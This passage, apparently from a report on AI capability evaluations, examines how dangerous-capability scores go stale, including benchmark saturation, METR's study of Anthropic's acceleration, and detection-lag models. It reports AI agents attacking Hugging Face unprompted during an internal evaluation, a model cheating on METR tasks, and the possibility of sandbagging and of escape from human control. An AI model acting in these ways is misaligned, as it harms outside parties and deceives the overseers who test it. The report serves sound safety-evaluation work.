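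News of the incident also came out faster than trial results do. The attack took place from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role eight days later, on July 21. The laboratory trial's results were published 180 days after its last session.

An incident can provide evidence of ability, propensity and opportunity together, whereas most tests examine only one. The models were able to break into Hugging Face, did so without anyone asking them to attack that company, and had found a way to reach it. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments.

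What an incident can't provide is a success rate, which requires the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. Failed attacks often go unnoticed, and companies may not disclose every successful one. Suppose agents have N opportunities to attack, attempt it with probability a, succeed with probability s, and that someone detects and reports a success with probability d. The expected number of reported incidents is then

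Reports = N × a × s × d

Reports of incidents could rise because models become more capable or more inclined to attack, because they have more opportunities, or because monitoring improves. At OpenAI, agents' working time per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October 2026. If opportunities grew at the same rate, the expected number of incidents would be 11 times as high even if the models became no more capable and no more inclined to attack. Better monitoring would further increase the number reported.

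METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, or roughly 58%, had joined the attack on Hugging Face. But the agents were exchanging messages, so their decisions were not independent, and that share is weak evidence of how often a new group would start such an attack. To estimate that, testers would have to rebuild the situation in a closed environment and run it many times with separate groups.

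### Newer scores would settle only some of the conflicts

Like the benchmarks, evidence from outside the tests shows that AI has become much more capable, but it supports different expectations about what AI will do in practice. The public hacking scores made AI look too weak, mainly because they were old. Running the same tests on newer models would have reduced this discrepancy.

Rerunning the Virology Capabilities Test on newer models would not resolve the conflict between its scores and the laboratory trial, and could make it look worse. Testers can score every new model, while the only large laboratory trial used models from 2025. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the test, but it was released many months after the models in the trial. The fair comparison is with o3's score of 43.8%, because the beginners in the trial had access to o3. That comparison still shows a wide gap between answering experts'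 questions and helping a beginner finish the work.

No such match is possible yet for persuasion or long research tasks. Testers could run MakeMeSay on the six models that Hackenburg and colleagues used and see whether the most persuasive models also score highest. For research tasks, METR and OpenAI would have to measure the same model on both kinds of work and time the same kind of expert. Until they do, nobody can say how much of Naam's ratio comes from the difference between tasks and how much from extrapolating from older models.

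## Tests before release: who runs them, and how often

AI companies run most of their tests for dangerous capabilities around the release of a new model, so the tests recur about as often as the releases. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, lists the 2026 release dates for Anthropic's Opus models: Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22. The gaps were 42, 57 and 60 days. A tracker can't keep all its Anthropic scores within about two months of current, however, because Anthropic changes or drops many tests between system cards, and some of its strongest models never get a public card.

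### What triggers a new round of tests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which sets out when the company will assess its models and what it will do about the results. In all three, the main trigger for an assessment is a new model.

Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training and publishes a system card with each release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company also writes Risk Reports, which cover all its models at once and follow a separate schedule. Anthropic published these reports in February and August 2026.

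The April 2025 second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also calls for new tests when a minor update brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability, or when people can use an existing model in new ways that make the old results unreliable. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model, and another for any later version of that model that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

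Some earlier frameworks set numerical triggers for testing. In May 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Triggers based on elicitation help keep results current because they can make a company retest a model that hasn't changed. If only a release triggers testing, a model keeps its old score while people find better ways to use it.

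Not every release gets every kind of test. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Opus 5 for biological risk. It skipped expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous help, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people. Its reason was that Opus 5 did not go beyond Claude Mythos 5, which it had already assessed.

That is a sensible way to save effort, but the automated tests did not clearly support it. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on most of them and did slightly better on some. Anthropic judged Opus 5 the weaker model partly because of a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that bind one target but not a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 ran twice, at different effort settings. It delivered 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second, because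 it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

The experiment tested something that the shorter tasks did not cover, but it had three runs, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done such experiments at scale. A tracker that copied only the automated scores would have ranked the two models differently than Anthropic did.

### One suite through four system cards

Anthropic's tests of AI research ability show how a test can lose its purpose within months. They include making a piece of chip code run faster, speeding up the training of a small language model, and writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. Anthropic designed these as "rule-out" tests, meaning that if a model failed them, the company could be confident that the model lacked abilities it would probably need to speed up AI research significantly.

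Anthropic ran such tasks for Claude Opus 4.5. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a result from the card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| System card | What happened to the AI research tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Anthropic ran the suite |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic ran it again and described the tasks in detail |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model completed two of three tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours |
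| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | The model passed the thresholds on all but two tasks, and Anthropic reported some of the scores for comparison only |

Opus 5 made the chip code 449 times faster, exceeding the 300-fold gain that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human effort. On the compiler task, it passed 81% of the complex tests, below the 90% threshold. It also missed the threshold on a forecasting task that the older Opus 4.7 had passed. Anthropic left out most tasks with a maximum score because they no longer distinguished between recent models, and it added a harder version of the language-model task that starts from code people have already optimised.

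Anthropic now bases its conclusion about Opus 5's ability to do AI research mainly on its staff's experience of using the model. Staff thought it was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic also uses an internal index of benchmark scores and some productivity measures that it publishes only in part. But thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests are fully saturated and the company is "going on vibes", and he sees no sign of a fix.

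Staff experience may well be better evidence than a saturated test, since it covers real work. But outsiders can't replicate it, and Anthropic has not always handled such evidence well. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on AI research. METR thought the survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

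The internal index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is easier to follow over time. However, the company recalculates every model's score whenever it adds new results, so a score copied from one card may differ in the next even if the model wasn't retested. These shifts are within the error bars, but so are some of the differences between models. For example, Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% confidence interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4).

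### Rerun, revised or dropped

Other tests in the Opus 5 card fared differently:

| Test | What Anthropic did for Opus 5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Reran it unchanged | – |
| RNA design task | Reran it with two extra measures | The extra measures separate recent models better |
| CyberGym, a hacking benchmark | Dropped it | Saturated |
| CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym, also for hacking | Added them | – |
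| Expert red-teaming and uplift trials in biology | Skipped them for this model | Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5 |

The virology test is the best of these for a tracker because Anthropic kept it the same. Opus 4.8 scored 47%, Mythos 5 scored 56% and Opus 5 scored 59%, which is 11 percentage points above the record TakeOverBench listed in April. Anthropic reports the highest score from any snapshot, including a version without safeguards, so the released model may not get exactly the same score.

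The system card for Opus 4.5 included Cybench, but the hacking tests listed for Opus 5 do not. TakeOverBench includes Cybench partly because people were still using it, and that reason has weakened.

Anthropic did repeat ExploitBench, and scores rose sharply between two cards. In this test, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and tries to build a working attack. Across all its runs, Opus 4.8 produced two attacks that gave full control over what code the engine ran. Opus 5 produced 99, and Mythos 5 produced 132. The two Opus models were released 57 days apart, so a tracker that missed one card would still have shown results from a model that almost always failed.

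METR's time horizon provides a longer series of outside results for OpenAI's models. METR measured it for GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it rebuilt the task suite before testing GPT-5.6 Sol, and that result shows very little about how far the model had advanced. Even with the model's cheating counted as failure, METR (2026) gave its horizon a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating widened the interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

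METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but it had to rely on other evidence, namely the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. When an outside test fails in this way, the outside evaluator's conclusion depends more on the company's own numbers.

### Ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside groups that tested the model before release. METR had access for ten business days through an API, which lets software send requests to the model. METR used five tasks, including the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly.

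METR wanted to find out whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not assess alignment or check whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found moderate improvements over Claude Fable 5.1 rather than a sudden jump. METR saw weaknesses on long tasks that a human specialist would probably have avoided, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the outside findings as consistent with its own conclusion that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic described METR's work in much the same way when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The description is accurate,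 but the findings give Anthropic's conclusion only limited support, since a ten-day test of one model can't measure how fast a whole company is moving.

The terms of access also affect how far readers can rely on a review. METR received no payment for the Opus 5.5 work. It wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post.

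METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In return for accepting these terms, METR received a version of the model called "railfree", the model's unedited chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about risk, none of which an ordinary customer would get.

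### Less time and longer tests

Ten working days is generous by some accounts. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. Researchers often share a single API connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they can't make up for the short time by running more attempts at once.

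Tests are getting longer. Anthropic's ExploitBench test consisted of 410 runs: five attempts at each of 41 flaws, under each of two versions of the procedure. Each run could last up to 12 hours, for a maximum of 4,920 hours. To be sure of finishing in ten business days (two calendar weeks, or 336 hours), a tester would need to keep about 15 runs going at once, around the clock. That leaves no time for repairing tasks or checking suspicious results. METR's usual process for measuring time horizons also takes at least one to two weeks.

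New tasks can also be expensive to build. Clients asked EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, one that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million.

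Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says the testing windows are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". This is one person's view, but it fits the contracts, under which the company decides whether to grant access and can edit or block part of what the tester publishes.

More time before release would not solve the problem if the danger begins earlier. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during an internal evaluation. METR had already started to move away from testing one model at a time. In its November 2025 progress report, it planned periodic assessments of each company as a whole, using internal information as well as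 capability tests (METR, 2025).

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed public example of such an assessment. METR worked with the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its report on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, the use of computing power in training, and Anthropic's estimates of how much AI was helping.

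METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is the slope of Anthropic's internal index. If the index rose by b₀ points a year before October 2025 and b₁ points a year afterwards, the acceleration is

Acceleration = b₁ / b₀

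METR estimates this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, almost all the variations came out at around two.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that the steeper slope may partly reflect a single jump, because Mythos came from a much larger training run and such runs often bring a one-off gain. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, but 5 of those points came from the jump. The remaining 14 points imply an acceleration by a factor of 1.4, which is Ord's estimate. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the index was only the part Anthropic let it publish. If so, Ord's objection weakens the public case for a doubling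 but may not refute METR's judgement.

METR's estimate was also lower, at 1.4, when it included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic was catching up after a slow period. Another is that Anthropic had tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals had, in which case the comparison understates its progress. These explanations have different implications for what happens next, and the public data aren't enough to tell which is right.

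METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it is very unsure of that number. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR considered these ratings very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort in informal polls and because an individual's speed is not the same as the company's.

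### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which the company has treated as a sustained doubling of the pace caused by AI. In August it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR got a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to 80,000 Hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

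Whether Anthropic had reached the threshold depends partly on how one reads it. One reading requires AI alone to double the pace. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 2, it raised the pace only to 1.8, which falls short. The other reading requires the overall pace to double with AI as the main cause, and by that reading Anthropic was at the threshold or very close to it. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is much larger than the difference between these readings, so no measurement of this kind could have shown exactly when the company crossed the threshold.

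80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic, in the latest filing for its stock-market listing, says it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling in the Opus 5.5 card. A finding about a whole company's progress, published on the day of a release, can evidently go out of date before the next release.

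### The redacted evidence and the unreleased models

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR was still allowed to tell readers how much access it had, that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether a finding depended on that material.

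Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere would increase the risks METR is worried about, but it also serves the company's interests. Giving the full report to a government body or a second evaluator would allow someone to check the conclusions without publishing the methods.

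The study included three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Infobae explains that Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's estimate was higher because METR added newer, unreleased models.

Even a perfectly maintained tracker would therefore have scores that lag behind the best existing models. Model 2 had been finished for more than three months when METR published its report, and no public benchmark could include it. METR's capability update two weeks later, by Kinniment and colleagues, covered only public models. A tracker can show the best score among tested public models, but it should not present that score as the limit of what AI companies have.

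The absence of unreleased models from a tracker matters more for takeover risk than for most other uses. A customer choosing software can ignore a model that nobody can buy, but a company's strongest unreleased models may already be writing its code and running its experiments, with access to valuable systems. If an AI system escaped human control, it might well do so before anyone published a score for it.

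### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement in August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply. The code requires a full risk assessment before a company puts such a model on the European market, and lighter tests at trigger points the company sets in advance, such as a stage of training or an amount of computing power.

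The code also requires a company to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. There are exceptions, for instance if the model has not changed or if the company will release a more capable one within a month. A company that releases a new model every two months or so may seldom need to retest an old one under this rule.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. When they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an old one, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests, so a company can replace every benchmark from its previous report and still comply.

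SB 53 also covers models a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. This is the closest either law comes to regular reporting on unreleased models, but the summaries go to officials, so trackers can't use them.

New York's RAISE Act will add duties on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The shorter deadline does not require anyone to rerun a capability test.

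## Estimating how far behind an old score is

Release schedules and current laws don't guarantee that anyone will repeat a particular test, so readers often have to judge an old score without a newer one. They can use the score's age and a doubling time to estimate how much models have probably improved since the test. They can also infer how newer models would score on it from those models' results on other benchmarks.

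### Where the delay comes from

Before a score appears on a tracker, someone has to test the model, someone has to publish the result, and the tracker's owner has to copy it. If the developer released the model on date R, testers ran it on date T and published on date P, and the tracker added the score on date K, the delay is

K − R = (T − R) + (P − T) + (K − P)

Any of these steps can take the longest. SecureBio had no virology test for Gemini 1.5 Pro until the model was more than a year old. The laboratory trial with beginners took 180 days to publish, and TakeOverBench still lacked METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 after 42 days. T − R is negative when a model is tested before release, as GPT-5.5 was.

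A score on the tracker keeps ageing until a newer model's score replaces it. This accounts for most of the 13 months that TakeOverBench showed for RepliBench in April 2026. Only about two months passed between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and AISI's introduction of the benchmark, so faster work on the original result could have shortened the 13 months by about two at most.

The release date is also an imperfect starting point, because a model can improve under the same name. After its earlier reports on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development). It completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A tracker that recorded only the model's name would not have shown the difference.

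### The doubling estimate

If an ability doubles every D months, then over a lag of L months it grows by a factor of

Growth = 2^(L/D)

The table applies this to three rows of TakeOverBench as they stood in April 2026. It uses doubling times of four months, which is close to recent estimates for METR's time horizon, and seven months, the original estimate.

| Row | Age in months | Growth if D = 4 | Growth if D = 7 |
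|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon planning | 4 | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| Cyber-offence | 6 | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Self-proliferation (RepliBench) | 13 | 9.5 times | 3.6 times |

For RepliBench, 13 months is 3.25 doublings at the faster pace and about 1.9 at the slower one. The choice of doubling time makes little difference to the estimate for a four-month-old score, but after 13 months the faster pace gives an estimate 2.6 times as large as the slower one.

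These factors apply to the length of task a model can complete, so multiplying RepliBench's 68% by 9.5 makes no sense. Estimating a new score requires a curve that relates ability to success. On the type of curve METR uses, with an invented but plausible slope (β = 0.7), each doubling of task length adds 0.7 to the log-odds of success. A score of 68% would then rise to about 89% with a seven-month doubling time and 95% with a four-month one. These numbers are only illustrative, since the calculation treats the whole benchmark as a single task, but they show how a large gain in ability can produce a modest gain in score.

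METR's own results allow a rough check of the formula. On the current scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The formula predicts eight hours with a four-month doubling time and just over three hours with a seven-month one. Both predictions are too low, although the higher one is within the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours.

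### Does self-replication grow like time horizon?

The RepliBench estimate assumes that the ability to self-replicate improves at the same pace as METR's time horizon. This is plausible because much of the work is ordinary software administration, and METR found similar growth rates in several other fields. But nobody appears to have measured a doubling time for self-replication. AISI's RepliBench results don't translate directly into a doubling time because they are success rates rather than task lengths.

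The assumption could fail because replication is a chain of stages. In the earlier example, a model with success rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30% on four stages completed the chain about 9% of the time. If progress in AI raised the two strongest stages to 100% and left the others unchanged, the model would complete the chain only 12% of the time. If progress raised the two weakest stages to 90% instead, that figure would be 58%. The same general trend could therefore accompany either almost no change in self-replication or a sudden jump.

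Real-world replication also depends on what other people do. If banks tighten identity checks or cloud providers look harder for suspicious accounts, replication would become harder for a model of the same ability. Time horizon isn't affected in this way, because METR's tasks have no opponents who adapt.

### How testers can miss a dangerous ability

Even testers who test every new model immediately can be late to notice a dangerous ability if they lack a suitable test. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity, on which the best AI system has a true level yₜ at time t. The function r(y) is the sensitivity of the available tests at each level y. The testers' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

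The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level y is

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ

This is the probability that every test between y and the true level misses. If the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level, and y* is a danger threshold that the system has already passed, the probability that nobody has detected the crossing is

P(missed) = exp(−k(yₜ − y*))

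With k = 0.5, for example, the chance that testers have missed a system is 61% if it is one unit above the threshold and 22% if it is three units above.

Bova and colleagues work through cases on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5 and a true level that rises by one unit per time step. The sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 in the table are inferred from their results.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag if detected, in steps |
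|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | Almost none | 0.5 |
| 0.5 at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 40% | 1.27 |

An average lag can mislead because it leaves out the crossings that nobody ever detects. The fourth row has a shorter average lag than the second for this reason, even though its tests are worse. A tracker would have the same problem if it measured its delay only from the scores it eventually received.

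Testers with a limited budget have to choose which levels of ability their tests will be sensitive to. If they build tests only for abilities close to those of current systems, Bova and colleagues expect the testers' estimates to fall further behind. Testers use their last estimate to decide what to build next, so an estimate that is too low leads to tests that are too easy. If they build tests only around a distant danger threshold, they can't see AI systems approaching it. They may take the lack of positive results as reassurance and cut spending on tests, and harm may occur below the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the frontier and tests of more severe abilities. Testers who start late have to build more in less time, with less information about which abilities to target.

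Delays in publication add to the problem. With constant sensitivity, the estimate is below the true level by about 1/k on average. If the true level rises by v units per month and readers see results that are L months old, then

Total shortfall ≈ 1/k + vL

With k = 0.5, v = 1 and L = 2, the shortfall is four units, two from insensitive tests and two from delay. If progress doubles in speed, the part due to delay rises to four and the total to six. Prompt publication therefore becomes more important as AI progress speeds up, even if the tests are as good as before.

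The model supports this general advice but can't give a lag in months. It puts all dangers on one scale and assumes that tests never give false alarms. Bova and colleagues also found it hard to infer real sensitivities from evaluations published by Apollo Research and METR. If AI models underperform on purpose, tests could become less sensitive as the danger rises.

### Estimating a score from other benchmarks

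A model that has never taken a particular test has usually taken others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this to put models and benchmarks on one scale, and their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope a. The expected score is

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

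A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope measures how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of the same difficulty. A model needs to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method relies on overlap. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both, because those models' scores show which benchmark is harder.

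The example below uses invented numbers to show how to estimate a missing score. Suppose test U is a common benchmark and test T is a self-replication test that nobody has run on the newest model.

| Model | Ability | Score on U | Score on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 130 | 18% | 40% |
| Old model B | 140 | 38% | 60% |
| New model | ? | 73% | ? |

The old models' scores imply that U has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. Rearranging the formula gives the new model's ability:

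C = 145 + ln(0.73/0.27)/0.1 ≈ 155

On T, the old models scored equally far below and above 50%, so its difficulty is halfway between their abilities, at 135. The logarithm of the odds rises by 0.81 over ten points, so the slope is 0.081. The new model's expected score on T is therefore

1 / (1 + e^(−0.081 × (155 − 135))) ≈ 84%

If the ability estimate were five points too high or too low, the expected score would be 77% or 88%, respectively. In practice, a program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch's current version also gives a range of plausible values for each.

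The formula fits benchmarks with many scores fairly closely. Ho and colleagues report that it explains, on average, 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. TakeOverBench lists only seven models for RepliBench, so an estimate for a newer model would be much less reliable. When almost every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, the fit tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty, so its predictions for stronger models will tend to be too low.

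The same data can help check the doubling estimate. Ho and colleagues found that abilities on their scale were closely related to METR's time horizons, and that progress at the frontier corresponded to horizons doubling every four to five months. This evidence is only partly independent, because they used METR's horizons to make the conversion. They also found that progress had been almost twice as fast since about April 2024. A doubling time measured before such a change would make an old score look less out of date than it is. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling in speed within two to three months, but it also falsely detected one in 38% of the simulations where the speed did not change.

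### How saturation destroys information

The formula also shows why a very high score says little about how capable a model is. Let p be the model's chance of success on a task. A small increase in ability raises p by a × p(1 − p) per unit, and the variance of a single attempt is p(1 − p). Statisticians measure the information that one attempt gives about ability by squaring the first quantity and dividing by the second:

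Information = [a × p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = a² × p(1 − p)

This is 0.25a² for a task that the model solves half the time and 0.0291a², about one ninth as much, for one that it solves 97% of the time.

| Chance of success | Information compared with a 50% task | Attempts needed to match 100 at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100 |
| 80% | 64% | 156 |
| 90% | 36% | 278 |
| 97% | 12% | 859 |
| 99% | 4% | 2,525 |

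Testers could make up for saturation by running more attempts if chance were the only source of error. But differences between harnesses and mistakes in the tasks also affect scores, and extra attempts don't remove them.

The loss can be much larger if such errors stay the same size near the top of the scale. *A benchmark is a sensor* assumes this for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, though it warns that scores actually vary less near the extremes. Under its assumption, a score of 50% would put a model's index at 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% at 176 ± 4. Under Epoch AI's current assumption that the noise shrinks near the extremes, the margin at 95% would be about 1.7. By the same reasoning, a 97% score carries one ninth as much information as a 50% score under Epoch's assumption, but only about one seventy-fourth as much if the noise is constant.

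A benchmark can also saturate far below 100%. ExploitGym asks models to exploit 898 known software flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack it requires. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore treats 65% as the maximum, so a model with a raw score of 63% would have 97% of the achievable points.

This loss of information helped convince some people that Claude Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, since both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests used to compare them. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym revealed a large gap. Some of the confusion also came from results for an early version of Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability was close to GPT-5.5's.

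### When dangerous abilities depart from the general trend

Estimating a dangerous ability from general benchmarks assumes that the ability rises with scores on those benchmarks. None of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used was designed to measure self-replication, persuasion or dangerous biology, and Cybench was the only one about hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index still contains almost no hacking benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate hacking index.

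On an earlier version of that hacking index, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An estimate of Mythos Preview's hacking ability from that trend would have been about seven months behind, even with up-to-date results for earlier models.

The hacking index can detect jumps like this, but it can't show whether hacking has improved faster than general ability over the long term, because Epoch AI scales its specialised indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. A self-replication index built the same way could not be used to test whether self-replication follows the general trend.

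Models also have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where an image was taken. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this kind of problem by estimating four abilities for each model instead of one. That could improve predictions for unusual models, but it requires enough benchmark scores to estimate all four, and tests of dangerous abilities often have very few.

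Another objection is that the scale depends on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each step. This matters most when a new model is far more capable than any tested model, because real scores constrain the curve only within the tested range. Beyond that range, the estimate relies on the curve's assumed shape. RepliBench has this problem because the best model with a published score dates from February 2025.

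An estimated score also can't show whether a particular model refuses the task, deliberately underperforms (sandbags) or is unexpectedly good at it, because it describes how a typical model of the same general ability would perform. Estimates are still useful for deciding which old tests to rerun first and for interpreting the new results. If a model with an expected score of 84% gets 40%, testers have a reason to look for refusals, a broken harness or sandbagging. But they can discover that gap only by running the test, just as Epoch could identify Mythos Preview's lead only because others had run the model on new hacking tests.

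## How to build and maintain a tracker

To judge an old or surprising score, a reader needs more than a model's name and a percentage. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The testers used different harnesses. Batzner and colleagues count both results as valid, but someone who saw only one would not know that the other was possible.

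Researchers have published standards for recording and reporting test results, but nobody appears to have published one for displaying takeover-relevant scores or keeping them current. Anyone who builds a tracker therefore has to infer most of the rules for doing this from how existing trackers have failed.

### The record behind each score

Every Eval Ever is a common file format for test results, launched in February 2026 by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for companies that report results on chemical and biological benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines results in the Every Eval Ever format with facts about the model, such as its release date.

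Together these cover most of the fields a tracker needs. The table fills them in for METR's first time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Field | Example | Basis for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and measure | METR's time horizon at 50% success | Batzner and colleagues |
| Benchmark version | Original version, about 170 tasks | Batzner and colleagues |
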